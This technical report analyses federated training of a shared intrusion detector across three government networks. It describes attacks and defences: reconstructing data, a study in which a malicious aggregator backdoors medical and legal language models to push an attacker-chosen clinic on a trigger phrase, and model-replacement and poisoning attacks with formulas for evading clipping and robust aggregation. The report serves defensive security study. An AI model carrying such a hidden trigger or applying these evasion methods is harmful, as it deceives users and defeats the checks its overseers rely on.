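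*ARES* applies a similar method to images, text and audio. Earlier attacks often added a layer at the start of the network, which participants might notice. ARES instead uses an existing fully connected layer. It recovers the values that enter this layer, then works backwards to the original input by searching for the simplest input that would produce them. This search assumes that a few numbers can describe most of an image, sound or text, and that participants normalise their data in the usual way.

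On ImageNet photographs, the reconstructions' similarity to the originals was 105 decibels with batches of 32 images and 42 with batches of 256. Differences are usually hard to see above about 40 decibels. The best earlier attacks scored about 19 and 15. To get past encrypted aggregation with ten participants, the researchers had to send each participant a different model, so checking that all participants received the same model would stop that version of the attack.

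*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that such attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. Common machine-learning software rejects or ignores layers that a participant's own copy of the model doesn't have. Altered weights also often form obvious patterns. Diana and colleagues give every unit in the first layer identical weights, and ARES does the same in a later layer, so anyone who checked the model for identical weights would find them.

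Attacks that produce the altered weights through training are harder to spot. One of them, SEER, can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li respond that SEER depends on batch normalisation, a technique that many newer models no longer use, and that ordinary local training overwrites the aggregator's changes. Later results from Diana and colleagues suggest that a few dozen local training steps aren't enough to stop every attack. But Diana and colleagues assume that participants never inspect the model, which seems unlikely for the operators of a classified network.

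### A backdoor in the returned model

An aggregator may want to corrupt the detector rather than extract data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* tests this on language models that answer medical, mental health and legal questions. The aggregator runs every round honestly, then trains the finished model a little further on examples that contain a trigger phrase. When a user asks for a clinic, the model answers the medical question and also recommends the clinic the attacker chose. It answers other questions much as before.

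In most settings, the backdoor worked in nearly all tests on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The extra training took about six minutes. It happens after the last round, so no honest update can weaken the backdoor before the participants start using the model.

The attack works best with examples that resemble the participants' data. With real data from participants, the backdoor worked 95% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers fell only from 7.7 to 7.5 out of 10. With public medical questions, the backdoor worked 32% of the time and quality fell to 5.8. With artificial examples, it worked 93% of the time, but quality fell to 4.7, which users would probably notice. The researchers therefore had the aggregator reconstruct suitable examples from the participants' updates, which worked even when the aggregator saw only the sum of those updates.

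An agency that both runs the aggregator and takes part in training could skip that step, because it has suitable logs of its own. It could train the detector to treat a certain combination of port, timing and file name as benign, and ordinary tests would show no loss of performance. The paper doesn't test detectors, but a detector's verdict is much simpler than a written answer, so planting a backdoor in a detector is probably no harder.

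### What the participants can check

The simplest check is for the domains to compare hashes of the model they received, which are short fingerprints that change if any weight changes. If the hashes travel through the aggregator, each domain has to sign its own so that the aggregator can't replace it. Pasquini and colleagues note that comparing hashes adds an exchange to the round, though the domains can sometimes combine it with the setup of the masks. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that all participants have the same model. A typical hash is 32 bytes long and describes a model that every domain already has, so it should be relatively easy to pass through a guard.

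Pasquini and colleagues also propose a check that needs no additional exchange. Each pair of domains derives its mask from both their shared seed and the model they received, so the masks cancel only if the models match. In the attack on the classified network, the other two domains receive the same altered model, so the mask of 30 between them still cancels. They compute the masks they share with the classified network as 55 and 20, but the classified network has the real model and might compute them as 81 and 46. It then sends 74, and the aggregator's total is 49, which reveals nothing about the true change of 1. Homomorphic encryption has no masks to tie to the model, so a federation that uses it should compare hashes.

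Neither check helps if every domain receives the same altered model. The domains can stop the aggregator from sending one by agreeing on the first model and computing every later model themselves from the sum of changes it announces. Suppose there are three domains and a weight is 10. If the aggregator announces a sum of 12, the average change is 4 and each domain computes a new weight of 14. The aggregator can't simply send a model with a weight of 17, but it can still produce that weight by announcing a sum of 21.

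The sum therefore needs checking too. *When the Aggregator Cheats* suggests protocols such as ELSA, which verify the aggregation, but warns that they add a lot of overhead for models with billions of weights. Emanuello and Golczynski's detector is far smaller than that.

A simpler option for three domains is for the aggregator to forward the signed messages 89, 97 and 26 to all of them, so that each can add the numbers itself and get 12. The masks still hide the individual changes, because the civilian agency doesn't know the mask of 20 that the two military networks share. This is easiest if the domains cancel any round with a missing message, because then they don't need the additional private masks. With homomorphic encryption, the domains can add the encrypted updates themselves and refuse to decrypt anything except the result.

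A domain that accepts models from the aggregator can test them before committing to a training round. In Wang and Li's method, a participant trains for five steps on 128 of its own records and watches the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in vulnerable layers. If these jump abnormally, the participant can sit out the round. The test takes less than a second and sends nothing across a security boundary. One attack on an image model produced a score of nearly 100 billion, while an honest model stayed below 4,000. An older test can also catch that crude attack, so the result is little evidence of how well the new test detects subtle canaries.

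| Check | Different models for different domains | Same altered model for everyone | Backdoor in the returned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing signed hashes | Stops it | No effect | No effect if everyone gets the same model |
| Binding masks to the model | Stops it | No effect | No effect if everyone gets the same model |
| Recomputing the model from a verified sum | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
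| Statistical test before training | May detect crude versions | May detect crude versions | Not designed for this |

An aggregator that also takes part in training could still try to plant a backdoor through its own update, as any participant could.

### What attestation proves

If the domains use an attested enclave as the aggregator, the chip computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Each domain checks the signature and compares the hash with the agreed program's hash before sending its update. If the program sends everyone the same model and adds the updates correctly, the server's owner can't carry out any of the attacks above.

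Attestation shows that a particular program is running on a genuine chip. It doesn't show that the program is free of errors, so the domains would have to review the code. It also doesn't normally show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

Google uses attestation in its confidential federated computations, a system for learning from data on phones. The phones encrypt their data under a policy that specifies which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, releases the decryption keys only to programs that satisfy the policy. Google publishes the code so outsiders can examine it. The owners of the government domains could write a similar joint policy, though they might prefer to review the code among themselves rather than publish it.

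### Reading an enclave's memory

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail records the encrypted data passing through it. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a third attack, WireTap, which targets the memory connection of servers with Intel's SGX enclaves.

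TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the fact that current chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value until the encryption key changes. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at an address therefore knows that the data has repeated, and enough of these repeats can reveal a secret key. *TEE Anchor* notes that fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware.

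According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestations on machines with Intel's TDX technology. This is worse than exposing the contents of one enclave, because someone with the key could run a program that copies every update and produce a validly signed attestation that it is the agreed program. The domains would check the signature, find nothing wrong and send their updates.

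*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks require physical access, so machines in well-guarded data centres are safer. But the agency that runs a data centre can still reach its own servers, and in a government federation that agency may be the main concern. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements from the organisation responsible for a machine, and *Proof of Cloud* aims to assure users of which data centre a protected machine is in. Either could make it harder to move the aggregator secretly to an unguarded machine. The domains would still have to trust the staff on site, or require people from two domains to be present whenever someone opens the server.

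*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also presents an attack that needs no physical device, so guards and locked doors don't prevent it. The attack uses software flaws to run code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan chips and extract the root secret behind their attestation keys. Someone with this secret can make an outdated machine appear fully updated. But the paper demonstrates the attack only on Milan, an older generation, and a federation could refuse attestations from those chips.

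More attacks seem likely. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also cites a 2021 attack that deliberately caused hardware faults and a 2025 attack, BadRAM, that manipulated memory addresses. Relying on an enclave alone to protect a classified network's updates would therefore be risky. If the domains mask their updates before sending them to the enclave, a broken enclave exposes only the sum, although the enclave's owner could then tamper with the model.

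### Who could run the aggregator

No known public plan names an operator for such a federation, and each obvious candidate has a drawback. CISA has no authority over the military networks. The Cyber Defense Command may be able to see both military updates, which would let it work out the civilian agency's update without tampering with the model. The civilian agency may not want the NSA, an intelligence agency, to choose the model that the civilian agency trains on its own logs.

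An Energy Department laboratory might be more neutral, because it would contribute no logs to the federation. The three nuclear weapons laboratories also have relevant experience from their language model. The classified network's owner would still have to authorize the laboratory to handle that network's updates.

Splitting the aggregator's role among several operators can help if they are independent. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers. Each update arrives as three random shares, and each server holds two of them. The classified network's change of 1 might become 38, 91 and 72, which add up to 201, or 1 modulo 100. One server would hold 38 and 91, another 91 and 72, and the third 72 and 38, so no server could work out the change alone. After adding the updates, each server computes the new model and compares its hash with the others', and the protocol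 stops if the hashes differ.

A single dishonest server therefore can't change the model unnoticed, but any two servers together hold all three shares and can read every update. If CISA, the Cyber Defense Command and the NSA each ran one server, General Rudd would be in charge of the last two.

*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses one aggregator to add the updates and intermediate servers to pass on authentication codes for the model. A participant that receives conflicting codes stops training. This helps against model inconsistency, where the aggregator sends different models to different participants, but it doesn't stop an aggregator from sending everyone the same altered model.

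A federation of three domains may not need a trusted operator. If the domains have verified one another's keys and recompute the sum and the model, the aggregator only has to forward messages. It could still delay or drop them, but it couldn't read an individual update or change the model unnoticed, so it would matter much less which agency ran it.

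## Poisoned updates from a compromised domain

An intruder in the least protected domain can plant a backdoor in the shared detector, so that it scores one kind of attack traffic as benign. The next round of training delivers the backdoor to every domain, whereas corrupting one of three separate detectors would not help the intruder against the other two networks. The intruder can then use that traffic against the classified network without having had access to it during training. Because every participant receives the shared model, the intruder can also test the backdoor on the civilian agency's copy first.

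The checks that stop an aggregator from tampering don't protect against a poisoned update. If the domains recompute the model from a verified sum, the sum is correct but includes that update.

An intruder can poison the model by generating activity that the domain logs and trains on, or by taking over the training system and sending a false update. Generating activity requires much less access, but a false update is far more powerful.

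### Teaching the detector through the logs

An intruder who repeats a malicious activity often enough while a domain is collecting training logs can cause an anomaly detector to learn it as normal. The intruder needs only ordinary access, such as control of one infected computer, and doesn't have to alter the training software. The agreed program still computes the domain's update correctly from those logs, so an audit of the program would find nothing wrong.

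Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on a detector for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020). A gateway in each home trains a model on the devices' traffic and sends it to an aggregator. *DÏoT* (2018), which introduced the detector, assumes that the devices are clean when training begins but acknowledges that an attacker could poison later retraining.

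The attacker has to inject malicious traffic slowly enough that the existing detector doesn't flag it and exclude it from training. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on average, the detector raised no alarm until the malicious traffic reached about 37% of the volume of benign traffic.

They then simulated 100 gateways, using real traffic from the devices and from Mirai malware. When malicious traffic on 20 of the gateways equalled 35% of the benign volume, the shared detector classified all the attack traffic as normal and still classified all ordinary traffic correctly. The attack succeeded completely unless it reached 5% of the gateways or fewer.

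Two defences failed. One sorted the gateways' models into two groups and discarded the smaller. With 25 poisoned gateways, this worked when malicious traffic was 30% of the benign volume, but not when the attacker reduced it to 20%. With three domains, this rule would discard one domain every round, even if all three were honest. The other defence clipped the updates and added noise. The backdoor still worked completely after four rounds. At the highest noise level, the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for an operations centre.

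One compromised domain among three is a larger share than 20 gateways among 100. But each gateway had only about 3,000 packets to train on, so the attacker needed only a few hundred malicious ones. On a network that logs a million events a day, 20% would be 200,000 events, which somebody would probably notice. A narrower backdoor might need far fewer malicious events, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

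Emanuello and Golczynski avoided the problem by training on the days before their red team began work. An operating agency can't be sure which days were clean. It could train on logs several months old and remove any intrusions it has discovered since, but the detector would then be slower to learn changes in normal activity.

A classifier is harder to poison through activity alone, because the attacker also has to get the activity mislabelled. But if a domain labels its logs automatically from a list of known malicious servers, an attacker can get a "benign" label by using a server that isn't on the list yet.

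### Sending a false update

An intruder who controls a domain's training system can send any numbers at all. Suppose that the civilian agency is compromised, and the attacker wants the average change in one weight to be 10. The two military networks send 7 and 1 as before. The attacker therefore sends

$$3 \times 10 - (7 + 1) = 22$$

instead of the agency's honest 4, and the average of 22, 7 and 1 is exactly 10.

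Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model that does its ordinary job well and also contains the backdoor. For every weight, the attacker then calculates the change that will make the average equal to that model. If $G$ is the current shared model and $X$ is the attacker's model, the attacker submits approximately

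$$G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which scales the combined update. In a plain average of three domains, $n/\eta$ is 3.

The formula assumes that the other participants' changes roughly cancel out, which is most accurate near the end of training. In the example, it would give 30 instead of 22, and the average would overshoot to 12.7. In a small federation, the compromised agency can correct for this by working out the other two domains' total from the previous round's sum and using it as an estimate for the current round.

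The attack is also less conspicuous when there are few participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to multiply their changes by 100, while an attacker in a federation of three only has to multiply its changes by 3.

Weighting by record counts gives more of this power to the largest domain. If the civilian agency has 60% of the records, it needs to send only 13 to produce an average of 10, while the classified network, with 10%, would have to send 55. A dishonest domain could also overstate its record count, so the domains should agree on fixed weights or a maximum.

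Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on image classification and next-word prediction. One attacker taking part in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Poisoning only the training data failed under the same conditions. When attackers took part repeatedly in the image test, the attack worked as well with 1% of participants as data poisoning did with 20%.

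The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training, though even a fairly weak one in the word model lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors lasted longest when their triggers were unlike anything in the honest participants' data. In the word model, 94% of the weights were in the embedding table, and participants changed only the rows for words they had seen, so they did not overwrite a backdoor whose trigger words were missing from their data. The same would probably be true of a detector with an embedding table if the attacker chose a file name that appears on no other network.

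*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement effective but less realistic than slow poisoning, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish. This is less reassuring with three domains, because a compromised domain takes part in every round and can keep renewing the backdoor. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also describes an attack method, Chameleon, designed so that backdoors keep working after the attacker stops taking part.

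### What clipping can stop

Clipping, which limits the length of each update, prevents the crudest form of model replacement. With a bound of 7, the attacker's update shrinks from 22 to 7, and the average becomes 5 instead of 10. The honest average was 4, so the attacker has moved the weight by only 1. But the attacker can move it again in the next round, and the honest domains' updates will counteract the change only if it makes the model worse on their own data.

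The bound also applies to the update as a whole, not to each weight. In Emanuello and Golczynski's detector, an update could spread its permitted length evenly over all 185,189 weights. An attacker who puts the same length into only the eight weights in one term's row can change each of them about 150 times as much. A backdoor that depends on a few weights can therefore fit within a limit that honest domains need for ordinary learning.

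Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some backdoors need much smaller updates than others. In their word-prediction model, backdoors that paired a rare trigger with a common target word needed the smallest updates. "Benign" is by far a detector's most common verdict, so training it to call a rare pattern benign may well need only a small update. With 5% of participants compromised, some backdoors still worked despite clipping and noise. Clipping tightly enough and adding enough noise to stop the backdoors also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

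Attackers can also plan for more sophisticated checks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their model to perform well on both ordinary and backdoor inputs while differing as little as possible from what the aggregator considers normal. The resulting updates passed several anomaly tests.

### Tests on intrusion detectors

Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested backdoors in intrusion detectors in *When Does Trust Help?* They divided public traffic datasets among ten simulated participants and had some of them train the shared classifier to label traffic records containing a trigger as benign. The trigger is a fixed amount added to several measurements in a record.

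They compared plain averaging with two defences that use a small set of trusted records held by the server. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to one the server computes from the trusted records. RepGuard, their own method, compares how each participant's model processes those records. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on one dataset, with a trigger of moderate size:

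| Compromised participants out of ten | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 64% |

The third row is closest to one domain in three. Even the best defence let the backdoor work three times out of four.

The backdoor's success depended heavily on the size of the trigger. With a trigger half as large, the backdoor worked 40% of the time under plain averaging and 10% under RepGuard. With a trigger twice as large, it worked almost every time under all three methods. Tusar and Sazid conclude that these defences make backdoors harder to carry out by forcing attackers to use larger triggers, which are easier to detect. But they created the triggers by changing numbers in records instead of generating traffic, so an attacker might not be able to produce some of them on a real network.

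In a harsher test, two of the ten participants used a large trigger and reversed the direction of their updates to damage the model. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over all classes, was 0.30 with plain averaging and 0.68 with RepGuard. The backdoor worked at least 93% of the time with either method. A defence can therefore improve a detector's ordinary performance without removing the backdoor, so good test scores don't show that a shared detector is safe.

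Some published claims about defences are hard to interpret. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, report 96.8% detection accuracy with up to 40% of participants malicious, but a backdoored detector could achieve the same accuracy. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports that several filters cut the success of backdoors to near zero. Tusar and Sazid offer one possible reason for such results. Some earlier defences for intrusion detectors tested for the backdoor using the attacker's exact trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. When Tusar and Sazid gave RepGuard the trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 12%.

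Adding noise to protect individual records didn't help much either. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, which is strong protection for a single record, the backdoor still worked 73% of the time. This makes sense because the noise hides individual records, and the attacker can poison as many as necessary.

The results varied widely between runs and datasets. On a dataset in which 96% of the traffic was benign, the defences reduced the success rate of even a large trigger from nearly 100% to between 40% and 59%. Tusar and Sazid repeated each test six times, and some differences from the first three runs shrank or disappeared, so small differences in the table mean little.

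The only one of these tests with three participants gives a more favourable result. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) had one participant reverse the labels on up to 60% of its training records. The shared detector's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%, while the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell to 84.33%. Muallem and colleagues suggest using such a fall to identify the attacker.

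But their shared detector combines models by voting, not averaging. Each of the three participants contributes 100 decision trees, so the two honest participants can outvote the attacker. This protects only what both honest domains have learned. If just one of them has labelled a new attack, the other honest domain's trees may vote with the attacker's. The poisoning they tested was also crude, because it reversed labels at random and ruined the attacker's own model. A backdoor leaves the attacker's model accurate on ordinary traffic, so comparing accuracy wouldn't expose it. Muallem and colleagues ran the experiment once and plan to test averaging in later work.

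Simple label flipping is often weak in other tests too. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an image study, found it ineffective unless the attackers relabelled most of the target class. Honest data can dilute false labels that contradict it, but it does much less against a backdoor, which uses inputs that honest data rarely contains.

### Would poisoning work in practice?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the best case that researchers exaggerate the danger. It objects that studies often assume 20% to 50% of participants are compromised. For an app with a billion users, even 25% would mean taking over 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of participants for poisoned data and 0.01% for false updates, which require control of the phone's software.

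At those levels, even with plain averaging, an image classifier's accuracy fell only from 86.6% without an attack to 85.1% with poisoned data and 82.9% with false updates. The losses were small partly because the server chooses only a small random group of phones for each round, so many rounds include no attacker. With simple clipping, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of participants were compromised.

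They also simulated 50 organisations that train on data from their users, some of whom supply poisoned data. The poisoned data had no effect on the shared model, again with plain averaging of the updates. They did not test false updates sent by the organisations themselves, because they consider this attack impractical. An attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained network and stay there throughout training, whereas most large data breaches are brief and only steal information.

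Few of these conditions hold for three government networks. One compromised domain is a third of the participants, and it takes part in every round. In the simulation, dozens of honest organisations diluted the poisoned updates, but here only two would. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that under plain averaging, a single sufficiently large false update can ruin the model completely.

The argument about long intrusions is also weaker here. Governments install detectors on their networks because they expect skilled intruders who try to stay hidden. Muallem and colleagues argue that it is wrong to assume that participants in intrusion detection are honest, because their networks include compromised machines and sometimes disloyal administrators. An isolated training system with few users would still be much harder to break into than an ordinary office computer, so false updates may remain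 less likely than poisoned logs.

Most importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even when the federation uses state-of-the-art defences. An intruder who wants to hide has little reason to ruin the detector, since the operators would notice and replace it. Their results therefore suggest that general sabotage is a modest risk in large federations, but provide little evidence about the risk of a backdoor in a small one.

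### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. These rules need to compare the domains' updates, which is difficult when the updates are encrypted. Even if the updates were unencrypted, the rules would offer only limited protection with three participants.

The simplest rule takes the median of the values for each weight:

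| Changes sent | Situation | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 1 | All three domains honest | 4 | 4 |
| 22, 7, 1 | Civilian agency compromised | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000, 7, 1 | The same, with a larger false update | 336 | 7 |
| 22, 7 | Only two domains, one compromised | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 22, 22, 1 | Two of three domains compromised | 15 | 22 |

If one of three domains is compromised, the median lies between the two honest values, however extreme the false update is. With only two domains, the median is the same as the average, so it gives no protection. If two of three domains are compromised, their updates can set the median to any value. Where the same team runs both military networks, an intruder in that team's systems might control two of the three updates.

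For each weight, the trimmed mean removes the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of bad participants it has to tolerate. With three domains and $f = 1$, only the middle value remains, so the result is the median again.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round. Suppose five domains send changes of 1, 4, 5, 7 and 22, and $f$ is 1. Krum compares each change with its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 25, 10, 5, 13 and 514, so Krum chooses the change of 5.

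With three domains and one attacker, $n - f - 2$ is zero, so there are no distances to add and Krum can't choose between updates. With four, only the nearest neighbour counts, and an attacker who lands next to one honest update gets the same score as that update. Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ participants, or five to tolerate one attacker. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same limit as a share of bad participants, which must stay below $(n-2)/2n$.

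Variants of Krum use more than one update. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, and Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then trims the values for each weight. The table shows how many participants each rule needs. The last column gives the accuracy Shejwalkar and colleagues measured with no attack, in an image test with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

| Rule | Participants needed for $f$ bad ones | For one bad one | Accuracy without an attack |
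|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Tolerates none | – | 86.6% |
| Median | $2f + 1$ | 3 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | $2f + 1$ | 3 | 86.6% |
| Krum | $2f + 3$ | 5 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging two updates | $2f + 5$ | 7 | 86.2% (averaging more than two) |
| Bulyan | $4f + 3$ | 7 | 81.1% |

The good results for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum depend on having many updates left to average, so they don't carry over to three domains. Krum did badly because it uses only one participant's update. It also sends that update to every participant as part of the new model, which defeats the purpose of encrypting updates to hide them from other domains.

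Robust aggregation rules such as Krum don't guarantee protection from backdoors, even with the minimum number of participants they require. Researchers designed these rules to stop attackers from preventing the model from learning, but a backdoor attacker wants the model to work well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited Krum by submitting a backdoored model very close to the current one. The honest updates were scattered, so the attacker's looked the most typical. With 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high chance that Krum would select the backdoored model outright.

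A federation could reach five or seven participants by counting civilian agencies separately. This helps only if one intruder can't control several of them. A single compromise of the monitoring tools from CISA's programme might expose all the agencies that use them.

### When honest domains look like attackers

Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median, assume that honest updates resemble one another and false ones stand out. This assumption fails when networks have different users, software and attackers. Suppose that only the classified network has labelled a new attack, and the weight that helps to detect it changes by 3 there and by 0 in the other two networks. Averaging the updates would change the shared weight by 1, but taking the median leaves it unchanged and so discards the knowledge that the other domains joined the federation to get.

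Experiments show the same problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that using the median reduced their word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% when there was no attack. Tusar and Sazid rebuilt P4P, a published defence that filters out participants that respond unusually to a test. Their version scored slightly worse than plain averaging on an intrusion dataset. They think the defence was excluding honest participants with unusual data, but note that they had to guess details that the original paper left out.

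No rule that uses only the updates can avoid this difficulty. Suppose an aggregator receives 7 from the unclassified military network, 1 from the classified network and 4 from a third domain, and must estimate the average of the honest updates given that at most one domain is compromised. If the unclassified network is compromised, the honest average is 2.5. If the classified network is compromised, it is 5.5. The aggregator receives the same three numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Because the two averages are 3 apart, that answer is wrong by at least 1.5 in one of the cases.

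For three domains, this minimum error is a quarter of the gap between the largest and smallest change. If all the domains drew their data from the same source, the gap and the error would shrink as they trained on more records. Here the gap reflects real differences between the networks, so collecting more logs won't remove it. Because of the same gap, a compromised civilian agency can set the median for this weight anywhere between 1 and 7 without sending a number that looks unusual.

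Outside information can help the aggregator, and FLTrust and RepGuard use trusted records as that information. In Tusar and Sazid's tests, RepGuard worked best when the participants' data differed most. The backdoor succeeded 48% of the time then, compared with 94% when their data was nearly alike. This is the opposite of what the argument above would suggest, but the results varied a lot between runs and didn't follow a steady trend. In a government federation, the domains would also have to find records that represent a classified network and that its owner would release to the aggregator.

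A more dependable precaution is for each domain to keep a second detector trained only on its own logs. A backdoor planted through the civilian agency can't reach a detector that the classified network trains alone. Fine-tuning the shared model doesn't provide the same protection, because its weights may already contain the backdoor and local logs may never include the trigger that would reveal it.

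## Checking updates that nobody can read

Robust aggregation compares the domains' individual updates, which encrypted aggregation is designed to hide. Suppose a compromised civilian agency sends a change of 22 and two military networks send 7 and 1. An aggregator that can read the updates would flag the 22. With encrypted aggregation, it obtains only the sum, 30, which three honest changes of 10 would also produce.

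*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) argues that existing robust rules are too resource-intensive to be practical under encryption, because the participants would need general-purpose secure computation to apply them. Researchers have mostly settled for simpler checks. A domain can prove that its hidden update is within a size limit, or split the update between servers that check it jointly. An attested enclave can read and check the updates inside protected hardware, but the domains then have to trust the chip.

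Size checks stop grossly oversized updates but not backdoors in general. With only three domains, rejecting an update that fails the check also exposes the updates from the two honest domains.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

RoFL adds size proofs to the masking protocol. Each domain puts every change into a commitment, which hides a number but prevents the sender from altering it later. For a change $w$ and a mask $r$, the commitment is the pair

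$$\left(g^{w}h^{r},\; g^{r}\right)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody knows a practical way to find an exponent from the result. The second part fixes the mask, so only one change fits the first part.

If all three domains are honest and use the same masks as in the earlier example, without the private ones, they send:

| Domain | Change | Total mask | First part | Second part |
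|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 4 | 85 | $g^{4}h^{85}$ | $g^{85}$ |
| Unclassified military network | 7 | −10 | $g^{7}h^{-10}$ | $g^{-10}$ |
| Classified military network | 1 | −75 | $g^{1}h^{-75}$ | $g^{-75}$ |

The aggregator multiplies the first parts. The masks cancel, leaving $g^{12}$, and because the sum is small, the aggregator can find 12 by searching. Real masks are far too large to guess this way. The aggregator computes the sum from the commitments themselves, so a domain can't prove that one number is small and then contribute a different one.

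The size check is called a range proof. If the limit is 7, the civilian agency can write its 4 as the binary digits 1, 0 and 0. It proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1, add up to the committed change. Three binary digits can represent at most 7, so a change of 22 can't pass. The agency has to answer a random challenge computed from its commitments, so it can't choose values to suit the challenge. Fresh random numbers in the answer keep the digits secret. Shifting the range allows negative changes.

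A domain could also use a mask that doesn't cancel. To catch this, the aggregator multiplies the second parts of all the commitments, which should give $g^0$, or 1. If the civilian agency had used 90 instead of 85, the result would be $g^5$, and the aggregator would abandon the round. This test doesn't identify the domain responsible. A further proof shows that both parts of each commitment use the same mask.

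The domains can also limit the length of the whole update by proving a limit on the sum of the squared changes. They still need a limit on each change, because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, a change of 10 has a square of 0, so it would add nothing to the sum.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) keeps the encoded update separate from the proof of its size. Baiyu Li explains in a talk on *ACORN* that the participant therefore also has to prove that the encoding is valid.

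In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), a participant proves that a change is within the limit by using the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. With a limit of 7 and a change of 4, the difference between their squares is 49 − 16 = 33, which is 25 + 4 + 4 + 0. The participant commits to the four roots (5, 2, 2 and 0) and proves that the equation holds. For a change of 22, the difference is negative, so no such roots exist.

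### What the proofs cost

RoFL and ACORN have been tested on updates somewhat larger than an update from Emanuello and Golczynski's detector, which has 185,189 weights. The tests ran on different machines, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| System and check | Weights in the update | Participant's computation | Server's time per participant | Upload per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
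| RoFL, limit on each weight | 262,000 | 154 seconds | 19–20 seconds | 51 MB |
| RoFL, limit on total length | 262,000 | 157 seconds | 19–20 seconds | 75 MB |
| RoFL, random sample of weights | 262,000 | 9 seconds | 3 seconds | About 51 MB |
| ACORN | 250,000 | Under 80 seconds | – | – |
| Armadillo, both limits | About 16,000 | About 15 seconds | 0.015 seconds, in batches | 0.66 MB |

The computation and bandwidth RoFL needs grow in proportion to the number of weights. For the detector, each domain would need just under two minutes of computation per round and would upload about 36 or 53 megabytes, depending on the check. In Lycklama and colleagues' training tests, the two checks used about 25 and 37 times as much bandwidth as masking alone. Government data centres could easily handle this load, but a cross-domain guard would have far more data to inspect.

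In the fastest version, the server checks a random sample of weights, which it chooses after receiving the commitments. Lycklama and colleagues set the chance of missing a bad update at one in 100 million, assuming that at least 0.5% of its weights exceed the limit. For the detector, that is about 926 weights, and the server would have to check around 3,650. But a backdoor might depend on only the eight weights in one row of the embedding table. If only those eight exceeded the limit, the server would catch the update about 15% of the time. With three domains, it is practical to check every weight, and the server should do so.

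Quantum computers are a more serious problem, because a large enough one could compute $r$ from $g^r$, which would remove the mask and reveal the change. An aggregator could therefore store RoFL's commitments and open them years later. Lycklama and colleagues also tested a lattice-based version. Its fastest variant took 208 seconds to prove a limit for 8,192 weights, so the detector would need about 80 minutes per round, which may be acceptable if the federation trains only occasionally.

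### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that an update has the right form and stays within the limit, but not that the domain's labels are correct, that its logs are free of activity planted by an intruder, or that the domain trained on its logs at all. If the limit is 7, an attacker who wants to send 22 can still send 7 with a valid proof.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this limit on update length on two image tasks, with 30 or 40 participants in each round. Without the limit, one attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. The limit prevented this. It also largely stopped an attacker who took part in every round and tried to make the model misclassify common kinds of image.

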